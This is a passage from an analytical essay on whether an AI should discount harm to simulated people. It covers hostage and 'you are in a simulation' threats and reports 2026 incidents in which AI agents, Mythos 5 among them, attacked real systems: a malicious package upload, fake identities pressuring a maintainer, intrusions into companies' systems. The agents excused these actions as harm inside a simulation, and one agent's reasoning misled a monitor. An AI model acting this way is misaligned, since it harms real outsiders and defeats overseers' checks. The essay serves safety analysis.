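With δ = 0, saving 10,000 people is worth 10,000·(1 − s). That is 100 when s is 0.99 and 0.01 when s is 0.999999. The ranking of earthly options stays the same, but anything that does not shrink along with them can now outweigh them. Suppose the AI expects that, if it is simulated, its simulators will save one person in base reality in return for letting 10,000 people here die. It accepts when

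s·1 > (1 − s)·10,000

or when s is above about 99.99%. At s = 1 no reward is necessary. Saving everyone and saving no one are both worth zero, so the AI has no reason left to protect anybody here, and a slight preference for using less electricity would be enough to make it stop.

An AI might well reach such probabilities. Bostrom notes that evidence against his first two statements is evidence for the third. If civilization approached technological maturity without disaster and AI systems began to run simulations of history, both alternatives to being simulated would look much less likely. The AI would then be most confident that people do not count at the time when it had the most power over them.

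Bostrom also suggests that unusually important individuals have an extra reason to think they are simulated. Simulators may prefer to simulate world-historical figures, and may fill the other roles with extras who have no experiences. The first superintelligence would be about as important as anyone in history. The possibility that its patients are extras also affects an AI with a relative rule, since it cannot help patients who feel nothing. But evidence that the patients do feel pain would change that AI's belief about them. Under an absolute rule with δ = 0, the patients' pain counts for nothing in a simulation, even if the AI is sure the pain is real.

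The AI would also be careless about experiments. The philosopher Preston Greene has argued that if people found proof that they were simulated, their history would stop resembling an unsimulated one, and the simulators might end the simulation. Bostrom agrees that it would probably be wiser not to run a decisive test. But everyone who would die in the shutdown is simulated, so an AI with δ = 0 would give their deaths no weight and would run the test for any benefit in base reality.

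An attacker who wants the hospital's AI to abandon its patients could also try to convince it that the hospital is a simulation instead of threatening it. AI agents in 2026 sometimes mistook real situations for simulations even when no one was trying to deceive them.

A small positive δ removes the tie. At s = 1 and δ = 0.001, saving 10,000 people is worth 10 and saving no one is worth 0, so the AI keeps saving people. A designer using an absolute rule must choose between an AI that might stop caring about everyone and one that a large enough threat can influence.

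### The same threats under a relative rule

Under a relative rule, the AI's concern for people doesn't shrink as s rises, but the AI is still vulnerable to location threats. Suppose a threatener claims to be running 999 copies of the hospital and its AI for each real one. It will kill all 100 patients in every copy whose AI refuses a demand, and meeting the demand would kill 20 patients in the real hospital. If the AI believes this, it gives itself one chance in a thousand of being real. It then expects refusing to kill 99.9 patients and complying to kill 0.02, so it complies. With an absolute discount of zero, the deaths from refusing would count for nothing, so the AI would refuse.

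The rules' results are reversed for a hostage threat. Suppose the earlier threatener, who has a million copies of an emulated person, demands control of the hospital's computers. At full weight, complying would prevent 10,000 units of expected harm to the hostages and cause 5,000 units of harm to the patients. Let δ be 0.1.

| Rule | Probability that our world is simulated (s) | Weighted harm to hostages from refusing | Weighted harm to patients from complying | Does the AI give in? |
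|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Any | 1,000 | 5,000 | No |
| Absolute | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | No |
| Absolute | 0.5 | 1,000 | 2,750 | No |
| Absolute | 0.9 | 1,000 | 950 | Yes |
| Absolute | 0.99 | 1,000 | 545 | Yes |

Under the absolute rule, the hostages have a weight of 0.1 whatever our world is, because they are in a simulation either way. The patients have a weight of 1 if our world is base reality and 0.1 if it isn't. So a hostage's weight, measured against a patient's, is

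δ / (1 − s + s·δ)

This equals δ when s is 0 and rises to 1 as s approaches 1. If everyone is simulated, the rule does not favor the patients, and the threat is as strong as it would be without a discount. In this example the AI gives in once s passes about 0.89. A threatener could therefore improve its chances by persuading the AI to raise s, for example with Bostrom's simulation argument.

If δ = 0, the hostages have no weight at any value of s, while the patients' weight falls as s rises. At s = 1 the patients have no weight either, so the AI is indifferent between refusing and handing over the hospital.

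A designer can repair this by applying the discount once for each level of simulation. If our world is simulated, the patients then have a weight of δ and the hostages, one level further down, have δ². The relative weight of a hostage becomes

[(1 − s)·δ + s·δ²] / (1 − s + s·δ) = δ

for every s below 1, and also at s = 1 if δ is above zero. At s = 0.9 the hostages' harm falls from 1,000 to 190 against the patients' 950, and the AI refuses. This is the earlier combination of Armstrong's realism weight with a discount on hostages, where r(w) is 1 for base reality and δ for a simulated world. It gives some protection against both kinds of threat, though not against unlimited copies or hostages.

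### Drawing the line

Each rule needs a definition of who is inside a simulation. If the test is whether a computation produces the person's mind, it classifies four difficult cases as follows.

| Case | Relative rule | Absolute rule, our world real | Absolute rule, our world simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with a biological brain in a virtual environment | 1 | 1 | δ |
| An emulated person who works in the physical world through a robot | δ | δ | δ |
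| A person in a simulation run inside a simulation | δ | δ | δ |
| A biological population on a staged planet | 1 | 1 | δ |

A person in a virtual environment loses little of importance if her virtual house burns down, but if someone uses the environment to torture her, the pain is in a physical brain. If we defined harms inside simulations by the victim's surroundings, we would discount that pain, and a threatener's victims would no longer count once they wore headsets. It seems better to base the definition on where the victim's mind is.

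Under that choice, the AI would give an emulated person a tenth of the weight it gives a colleague, even if she performs surgery through the robot, pays rent on her server and has friends across the city. If she is conscious, her work has no obvious bearing on how much torture would hurt her, and *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that being a simulation doesn't by itself rule out consciousness. A designer could exempt emulated people who act in the physical world, but a threatener could then restore the full weight of a million hostages by giving each of them control of a small motor. The exemption would have to require something harder to fake, such as years of relationships with people outside the simulation, and it would still leave out newly emulated people who hadn't had time to form them.

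When simulations are nested, the weight the relative rule gives a person depends on where the AI is. Suppose people in our world run a simulation, and an AI inside it follows the same relative rule as an AI outside. The inner AI gives its neighbors full weight, while the outer AI gives them a weight of δ. The outer AI might shut the simulation down to free the hardware for a hospital, and the inner AI would do almost anything to stop it, even if the two agree on every fact. A threatener could exploit this by copying the AI into the simulation with the hostages, where the copy would give them full weight.

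Two AIs with an absolute rule would avoid this disagreement if they agreed about which world was base reality. But in a universe that simulates itself, there may be no fact for them to agree on. Wolpert holds that when a universe contains an exact simulation of itself, all the instances of a person are that person, and it is meaningless to ask which one is real. An absolute rule can't be applied without an answer to that question, because it gives one instance full weight and the others a weight of δ.

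The staged planet involves no computation. Bostrom mentions that one could make an argument like his about planets that an advanced civilization has seeded with life, or even about a "Truman-Show-ification", after the film about a man whose whole town is a television set. Like simulated people, the inhabitants could be wrong about their history and entirely at the mercy of whoever built the place. But both rules give them full weight if the planet is in base reality, so a discount offers no protection from someone who threatens them, or who threatens an AI that may be living among them. As with clones, the limit on such a threatener is how hard the victims are to make.

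## AI agents that took real targets for simulated ones in 2026

A discount works as intended only if the AI can tell simulated harm from real harm. During 2026, several AI agents attacked real computer systems while writing in their reasoning that the systems were simulated. The attacks are evidence about whether AIs can make this distinction reliably. They don't show how an AI with a discount would behave, because the developers had not given these agents one. The agents only had to tell a mock website from an ordinary one, which is easier than judging whether our world is base reality.

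### Mythos 5 and the package repository

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can hack before releasing them. In a typical exercise, the model must retrieve secret data from a fictional company's computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which a Claude model left the mock network and broke into outsiders' systems. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

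In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 machines belonged to security firms that routinely check new packages.

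In its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out between actions, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation. At one point it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack on real people, but then that it was fairly confident this internet was simulated. When the security firms' scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

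In its first account, on July 30, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation. By September it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward calling the internet simulated. Its researchers had shown the model's tool results to separate instances of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the surrounding context. These instances judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the results to be real in about 1% of its actions. It called them part of the simulation in 72% and did not address the question in the rest.

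The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on the upload, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. Less than a tenth of the record later, only about 15% did, although signs that the internet was real had kept accumulating. When the model acknowledged some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it withdrew the acknowledgment in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back in only 7%. In one exchange, it had put the chance of a real target at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

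Next, the researchers edited the evidence to include stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the same kind of action in about 45% of replays either way. The model stopped uploading the package by the original route only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

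### A replica of the whole internet

In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 lost contact with its assigned target and spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet and broke into several companies' systems. Later it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

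That was probably lucky. When Anthropic replayed the record from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The researchers then wrote the opening of its next piece of reasoning themselves. The model always backed off if they wrote that the environment was real, and never did if they wrote that it was a simulation.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that it was attacking a real company but wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part. The company had almost the same name as the fictional target. Further evidence that the company was real did not change the attack, but an explicit note that access was prohibited stopped it completely.

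### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, observed similar behavior in a separate test on July 25–28, 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

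Here AISI deliberately gave the models internet access. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, because it wanted to measure what the models could do at their best. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

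In some runs, setup errors made the task look impossible by permitted means. These errors cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents in other runs had the instructions they needed and still went out of bounds. In August, AISI said its evidence about what the agent had believed was mixed.

### Telling the model that the maintainer was real

In October, AISI researchers published a closer study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They replayed the worst run, starting just before the model submitted its code. An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, and the researchers edited that summary. They first removed words such as "persona", which made real people sound fictional, then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real outsider, was not an authorized target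 and would suffer real consequences. Another AI system generated the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section ordering it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25.

They also questioned the model directly, outside the task. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, also frequently attacked in situations where they gave that answer. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Claude models clearly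 contradicted their own answers.

Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, all of which favored a simulation. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use one. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a synthetic world, though it really was 2026. It occasionally argued that independent sources agreed because someone had built a very good fake. An agent that reasons this way can count both flaws in its surroundings and their absence as evidence of a simulation.

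### Belief or excuse

The main evidence for taking the agents' stated beliefs seriously is the research model, whose conduct changed completely with one assertion about whether its world was real. Mythos 5's search for a simulated way to upload its package also supports this. Anthropic also ran 150 mock exercises per model in which the only solution was out of bounds. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of them, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every severely harmful run, the model's reasoning treated something as fake. For Mythos 5, this was the whole environment in 76% of those runs and only the people in the other 24%. But the exercises were simulated, so the belief was correct.

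However, Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real, and an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into an outsider's system without ever calling its environment a simulation. Mythos 5 kept attacking a person it would describe as real if asked. In AISI's replays with all 16 clarifications, it increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated as the attack went on, although an AI grader judged that what it had seen in the meantime suggested the maintainer was real in 18 of 25 runs.

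Anthropic's single line stopped the upload, but AISI's 16 clarifications did not stop the attack. Timing may explain much of the difference. Anthropic placed its line immediately before the model's next action, whereas AISI put its clarifications in a long summary that still listed the attack among the next steps, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. In another Anthropic experiment, a reminder to leave outside systems alone stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three turns had passed.

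The belief that the target was simulated mattered, but it seems to have been partly a result of the attack it was supposed to justify. AISI's researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewards conclusions that let a model finish its task, though they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. Anthropic examined its training records and found no single cause. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest conduct on the grounds that a website or application was fake, and in those episodes, it was usually right about that.

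This is a more serious problem for a discount than an honest mistake, which better evidence can correct. Armstrong's realism weight can give an agent a reason to tamper with the evidence, but these agents could reinterpret the evidence they had without tampering with it. An AI with a discount would have an added reason to reinterpret evidence whenever concern for someone stood in the way of its goal.

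### How often models recognize a test

Some AI models often recognize when they are in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 mock hacking exercises. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in under 10%.

A discount depends more on the opposite error, taking something real for a simulation. Those exercises didn't measure this error, since a model that called everything fabricated would have scored 100%. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic contained reasoning about being in a simulation. Even a rate this low could produce many false alarms, because real tasks may vastly outnumber simulated ones. Suppose an AI declares 89% of simulated tasks and 0.76% of real ones to be simulated, and 9,900 of its next 10,000 tasks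 are real. It will correctly label 89 simulated tasks and mislabel roughly 75 real ones, so almost half of its declarations will be false. The two rates come from different settings, so this is only an illustration. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure both errors, using a benchmark that mixes records of tests with records of ordinary use.

It is harder to establish whether models act differently when they recognize a test, partly because a model may behave worse if it thinks its victims are fake but better if it thinks someone is checking its ethics. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an ethics test in only 2% of its runs and tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60%. Later Claude models suspected such a test much more often and almost never attacked, so AISI cannot tell whether they have better values or are better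 at spotting the test. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs although, or perhaps because, it usually stated that its surroundings were fabricated.

Studies also differ on how much recognizing a test affects a model's behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that a reasoning model's remarks about being in a test have little effect on its behavior, and one by Nayan and colleagues that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. What a model writes may also be a poor guide to whether it has recognized a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), every model studied distinguished tests from ordinary use somewhere in its internal processing, whether or not it mentioned the difference.

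Anthropic's investigators judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

### What a false belief does to a discounting AI

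Suppose a criminal wants control of a hospital's computers, and his having it would do 5,000 units of harm to patients. He tells the hospital's AI that it is in a security drill on a simulated copy of the hospital, and that handing over control is the last step. The AI values completing the drill at 100 units.

Let q be the probability the AI gives to the patients' being simulated, and e the probability that simulated patients would feel nothing. Physical patients get full weight, and simulated ones count only if they have experiences. The AI therefore multiplies the 5,000 units by

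(1 − q) + q·δ·(1 − e)

| q | e | δ | Weight on the patients | Expected harm | Does the AI hand over control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 250 | No |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 50 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.109 | 545 | No |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 50 | Yes |

With δ = 0, raising q from 0.95 to 0.99 changes the decision. Mythos 5 revised q by about that much when a researcher asked it to explain itself.

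The last row is closest to what happened in 2026. The agents thought their targets were scripted accounts and mock companies, which would feel nothing, and an AI can disregard those without a discount. With δ = 0, the criminal only has to convince the AI that the patients are simulated. Without a discount, the criminal also has to convince it that simulated patients feel nothing.

Mistaking a real hospital for a drill is much worse than mistaking a drill for a real hospital. The first error gains the AI 100 units but does 5,000 units of harm to real people, while the second makes it fail the drill and lose 100 units. The AI should therefore be more than 98% confident, with good reason, before it treats the patients as simulated. The 2026 agents were often more confident than that but mistaken.

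A relative rule doesn't avoid the problem, even though it never discounts the AI's own world. An AI that works through a terminal can conclude that its own world is an office full of testers, and that everything at the other end of the connection is a simulation running on their machines. The research model had concluded that almost the whole internet was such a simulation.

### Making a real hospital look simulated

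If an AI discounts harms inside simulations, anyone who can persuade it that its surroundings are simulated can remove its concern for the people in them. A criminal whose threats against simulated hostages fail could use this approach instead. It takes far less computing power, since he needs only a plausible story about a drill and perhaps a few planted signs that the surroundings are fake.

No attacker deceived the agents in Anthropic's incidents. Their prompts mistakenly said that there was no internet access, which was enough to start Mythos 5 on the wrong assumption. The research model's replays suggest that one sentence in an AI's reasoning can have a large effect, though an outside attacker could not normally insert one. Planted evidence of a simulation did not make Mythos 5 noticeably more willing to go out of bounds, but this may not be reassuring, because evidence against a simulation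 didn't make it less willing either. An AI whose values were designed to depend on whether it was in a simulation would presumably respond more to such evidence.

Having a second AI monitor the agent may not help, because an attacker who misleads the agent may mislead the monitor too. Anthropic gave the record of the PyPI incident to a monitor that reviews agents' work afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning had persuaded it that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

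The obvious remedy is for the AI to treat everyone as real unless something an outsider could not fake, such as confirmation from its operator through a secure channel, proves that they are simulated. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which cheema quotes, similarly recommends acting "as if the consequences may be real" even when Claude suspects a test. But operators make mistakes, as the prompts about internet access show. The remedy also gives some leverage back to threateners. A criminal with simulated hostages could present them as kidnapped people, and the AI would have to give them full weight until it could prove otherwise. He might manage this with ten hostages but would have trouble with a million, because so many missing people would attract attention.

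## The moral cost if most future minds are simulated

The AI agents of 2026 mistook real targets for simulated ones. Even a later AI that always knows who is simulated could do a lot of harm by discounting what happens in simulations, because simulated people may be able to suffer and may one day outnumber everyone else.

### A mostly simulated future

In one scenario from Saad's 2023 report, emulated people arrive in 2090. They can do any mental work that humans can, faster and for less money, and a virtual environment costs less than a robot body. Some countries temporarily ban emulated labor, but the bans hurt their economies, and emulated people end up doing most work nearly everywhere. In another scenario, home-made pathogens make the outdoors so dangerous that people upload themselves, and the biological population falls to zero over a few centuries. Saad calls such scenarios wild and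 speculative, and does not think any one of them is especially likely.

His probabilities, all from 2023, concern simulations that model at least tens of thousands of interacting minds. If no catastrophe or strict regulation intervenes, he puts the chance that people will run thousands of these within a century at over 90%. Most would contain no conscious minds. He sees about a 60% chance that conscious versions will become feasible if technological progress continues. If they do, he sees about a 60% chance that people will deliberately run them on a large scale, a 40% chance that people will run them without believing that anyone inside is conscious, and a 25% chance that nobody will run them on a large scale. The 60% and 40% overlap because different people could do each. Multiplying the 60% chance that conscious simulations become feasible by the 75% chance that people then run them on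 a large scale gives a 45% chance that both happen.

More recent surveys ask about digital minds, meaning any computer systems with experiences. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts. Their median estimates were 90% that such minds are possible in principle, 73% that someone will ever create one and 50% that this will happen by 2050. Assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system built by 2040, the median expert thought that digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously.

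The AI researchers surveyed in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gave a median probability of 25% that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and 70% by 2100, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers found less support among 247 people recruited through two consciousness conferences, 39% of whom selected future AI systems as a group with some conscious members, according to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026). The question had no "don't know" option, so the other 61% may include many who were unsure.

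A digital mind doesn't have to be an emulated person. If the discount covers every mind a computer produces, it also covers conscious AI systems, including the one applying the discount.

Saad also claims that much of the future's expected positive value lies in virtual paradises. Digital minds would need few resources and run fast, and a civilization could wait until the universe cools, when the same energy will allow more computing. Saad thinks our solar system alone might support trillions of simulated minds with better lives than ours, and that their friendships and achievements would be genuine. The claim assumes that creating additional happy people is good. Someone who rejects that assumption can ignore paradises that are never built, but still has to consider the simulated people who will exist anyway.

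### Why simulated suffering would count

Bostrom and Shulman accept substrate independence, the thesis that a system with the right computational structure can have experiences whether it is made of neurons or silicon. They infer that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious.

In one argument for the thesis, which also came up in Caviola and Saad's survey, a surgeon replaces a woman's neurons, one at a time, with chips that do the same job. She behaves as before and still says that her knee hurts. If experience required biology, her pain would have to fade or vanish at some point without her noticing, which is hard to believe. The argument depends on a chip being able to do everything a neuron does, which some neuroscientists would dispute.

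Bostrom and Shulman also tentatively propose that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functions and the same conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of.

The philosopher David Chalmers is more definite in *Reality+* (2022). He imagines an intelligence agency that tortures simulated humans to study their reactions. If they are conscious, he writes, this is "morally horrific". He thinks a perfect simulation of a brain would be conscious, so he also rejects killing five simulated people to save one ordinary person. He asks readers who find it absurd to sacrifice a human life for a few computer processes to imagine that we are the simulated ones, and to consider whether it would be acceptable for our simulators to kill five of us to save one of them.

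Chalmers finds it somewhat implausible that people in the top-level universe have a higher moral status. An absolute rule weighs harms as if they did. A designer could agree with Chalmers and still install the rule as a safety measure, but would then have to show that it prevents more harm than it causes.

### Why it might not count

John Searle, the best-known critic of the idea that computers can be conscious, objected that simulating a hurricane does not make a computer wet, so simulating a brain should not make it conscious. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) reply that a simulated calculator really does add. A simulation keeps a thing's abstract structure but not its material. Consciousness would therefore survive simulation if it is more like addition than wetness, and Searle's argument assumes that it is more like wetness.

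In 1981, Ned Block, another philosopher whose view Bostrom and Shulman reject, imagined a machine that talks by looking up each reply in an enormous list of sensible conversations. It could sound just like a person without having any intelligence. This is a good reason not to judge simulated people by their behavior alone, since a threatener could fill a server with programs that scream convincingly but feel nothing. It is a weaker reason to discount harm to emulated people, because an emulation reproduces the brain's internal processes as well as the person's behavior.

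Integrated information theory (IIT) is a more serious problem for emulated people. It equates experience with the way a system's physical parts constrain one another, and its measure Φ (phi) is how much of this influence disappears when the system is split into parts. Chandaria and colleagues describe a network of four units with a Φ of about 391, and a computer of 117 units that reproduces the network's output exactly but has a Φ below 6. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that an ordinary computer would probably break up into many small parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it runs. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that Giulio Tononi, who developed IIT, and Christof Koch conclude that a digitally simulated brain would not be conscious.

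But IIT does not restrict consciousness to biological brains. Under IIT, the woman with chips for neurons could still feel her knee even if an emulation of her on an ordinary server felt nothing. If IIT is right, a discount should therefore depend on the hardware a mind runs on rather than on whether the mind is simulated. Bostrom and Shulman reject IIT because it separates consciousness from its psychological functions, and so cannot explain why people talk about consciousness.

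The neuroscientist Anil Seth, one of Chandaria's coauthors, argues in his essay "The Mythology Of Conscious AI" that consciousness belongs to living systems rather than to computation, according to the newsletter *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*. He thinks feelings are the brain's estimates of the body's state, which it uses to keep the body alive. Milinkovic and Aru (2026), whom Chandaria and colleagues discuss, argue that brain activity is so tightly connected at every scale, from ion channels upward, that nobody can separate the program from the material. They allow that a non-biological system with the same properties could be conscious.

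None of these theories supports a weight of 0.001. If Seth is right, people simulated on ordinary computers probably deserve a weight of 0, and if Chalmers is right, they deserve 1. An AI that was certain of Seth's view would need no discount to ignore simulated hostages, but the discount matters when the AI is unsure.

Chandaria and colleagues handle this uncertainty with a weighted average. They multiply the probability that each kind of theory is right by the chance that the system is conscious if it is, and add up the results. A simplified version for an emulated person on an ordinary computer might look like this, with invented numbers:

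| What consciousness depends on | Probability that this is right | Chance that an emulated person is conscious if so | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Physical causal structure | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Being a living organism | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.500 |

The answer depends heavily on the first column of numbers. When Chandaria and colleagues took a generous reading of the evidence about current language models and changed only the weights on the theories, the result moved from 0.099 to 0.793. Still, a figure as low as 0.001 is difficult to reach, because it would require near certainty that consciousness does not depend on computation. In a 2020 survey that Caviola and Saad cite, functionalism about consciousness was the most common view among philosophers of mind, with 36% accepting or leaning toward it.

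### A million emulated people or a thousand others

During a power shortage, an AI with δ = 0.001 can keep the electricity on for either a data center with a million emulated people or a hospital with a thousand biological patients. Whoever loses power will die, and the emulated people have no backups. The AI is indifferent between the two options, and if the hospital had one more patient, the AI would let the million emulated people die.

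Let m be the weight that simulated people deserve in expectation. If there is a 50% chance that emulated people matter as much as anyone else and a 50% chance that they do not matter at all, m is 0.5 and the million count as 500,000. The AI underweights them by a factor of

m/δ = 0.5/0.001 = 500

Experts in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a median probability of 88% that brain simulations could in principle have experiences. If that probability applies to the emulated people in the data center, and conscious emulated people matter as much as other people, the AI's weight on harms to them is 880 times too small. If the chance that they are conscious is only 5%, the weight is still 50 times too small.

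More generally, let S be what an option would do for simulated people, counted at full weight, and B what the alternative would do for everyone else. The AI makes the wrong choice when

δ·S < B < m·S

For the million emulated people, this is any hospital with more than 1,000 and fewer than 500,000 patients. The discount doesn't change choices that affect only simulated people, because it shrinks both sides equally. If two drugs take the same resources, the AI will still give an emulated patient the better one. But most things that help simulated people use electricity or hardware that could help someone else, so the discount would affect a great many ordinary decisions.

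In Saad's scenario of emulated labor, there might be 10 billion emulated people and 100 million biological ones. At δ = 0.001, the 10 billion count as 10 million. The AI would then run the world for the benefit of the biological people, about 1% of the population, whose combined interests would outweigh everyone else's by ten to one.

The discount also affects who will exist. Suppose the resources for one biological person could support 100 simulated people with equally good lives. An AI with m = 0.5 would value the 100 at 50 and create them. An AI with δ = 0.001 would value them at 0.1 and choose the biological person. If it had resources for a billion biological people, it would forgo 100 billion simulated lives, with an expected value of 50 billion at m = 0.5. Saad suggests building both a biological and a virtual paradise if we are still unsure which minds are conscious. The discounting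 AI would have no reason to hedge unless a simulated person took less than about a thousandth of the resources a biological person needs.

### Weighing neglect against threats

A discount can be worth having despite these losses if threats would otherwise do enough damage. Let T₀ be the expected yearly loss from threats without the discount, and T_δ the loss with it. Let D be the number of decisions a year in which simulated people compete with others for something, f the fraction of them that the discount changes for the worse, and ℓ the average loss when it does. Counting simulated people at weight m throughout, the discount is worth having when

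T₀ − T_δ > D·f·ℓ

If the AI makes 100,000 such decisions a year, gets 1% of them wrong because of the discount, and loses ten lives each time, the discount leads to 10,000 deaths a year. If each successful threat would take 5,000 lives, the discount has to prevent more than two a year to save more lives than it loses. A successful ultimatum like the aliens' would take ten billion lives, so the discount would only have to lower the yearly chance of surrender by more than one in a million. The case for a discount is therefore strongest for rare and enormous threats.

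But T_δ should also include the victims of threats that are carried out anyway. If once every fifty years somebody doubts the AI's indifference and kills a million hostages to test it, that adds another 10,000 lives a year at m = 0.5. The required reduction in the chance of an extinction-level surrender then doubles to two in a million.

The harm from neglect also grows with the simulated population. If there are 10 billion emulated people and neglect kills one in a thousand of them each year, the expected loss is 5 million lives a year. To outweigh that loss, the discount would have to lower the yearly chance of surrendering the human race by more than one in 2,000.

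Nobody has a good estimate of how common such threats would be. People could already threaten vegans with cruelty to animals, and almost never do. But vegans are scattered and control little that a threatener wants, while an AI that runs a hospital or an army would control a lot.

The discount would do the least damage early on, when few emulated people live ordinary lives but a criminal might already be able to copy one stolen emulation a million times. A designer might therefore want to install it temporarily. But an AI with δ = 0.001 would judge its own correction by its existing values, as Fred did, and would conclude that starting to care about billions of simulated people was a mistake.

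The discount should be compared with a policy of refusing threats, not with having no defense. A policy of refusing threats leaves D·f·ℓ at zero because it does not affect ordinary decisions. If that policy would prevent nearly as many surrenders as the discount, the few additional surrenders the discount prevents must justify all the neglect it causes.

### Cruel simulations that the AI runs itself

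Saad lists several reasons why a superintelligent AI might create simulated people who suffer, without wanting to threaten or harm anyone. It could simulate history to get better at predicting humans, test its plans on simulated societies, or employ simulated workers. If confined, it might try out escape strategies on simulated guards. He notes that an AI could do all this even if it had the values of a virtuous person, except that it was indifferent to suffering in parts of its own program. A designer who sets δ to 0 for all simulations deliberately gives the AI that indifference.

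With a discount, the AI will run a simulation that harms N people by h each whenever the benefit b to everyone else satisfies

b > δ·N·h

A hospital's AI could forecast an epidemic by simulating a city of a million people a thousand times. If an average of 10,000 people die painfully in each run, the forecast causes 10 million simulated deaths. At δ = 0.001, these count as 10,000 deaths, so the AI would run the simulation if the forecast would save more than 10,000 real patients. At m = 0.5, the forecast would have to save more than 5 million. At δ = 0, the AI would run the simulation to save one patient. It would even choose it over a model in which nobody feels anything if the painful version were very slightly more accurate.

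This danger may be greater than the threats the discount is meant to stop. The AI has little reason to torture hostages after a refusal, but it has a reason to keep running painful simulations that produce useful forecasts. It might also run these simulations on far more hardware than any criminal could rent. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, cites a warning by Saad and Bradley that digital suffering "could quickly swamp" other suffering.

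Some danger would remain without the discount, because an AI might wrongly believe that its simulated people feel nothing, but better evidence can correct that belief.

Discounting only the simulations that other agents run, while giving full weight to the AI's own, would leave two loopholes. An AI that wanted to forecast an epidemic could pay a contractor to simulate it, and a threatener could restore its simulated hostages to full weight by transferring their server to the AI's account. A flat prohibition on running or commissioning painful simulations would be better, but its wording would have to cover every case because the AI would obey it without caring about the people it protects. Bostrom and Shulman think regulators may need to monitor even an AI's private thoughts to protect the minds inside them.

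### Discounting only harm made for leverage

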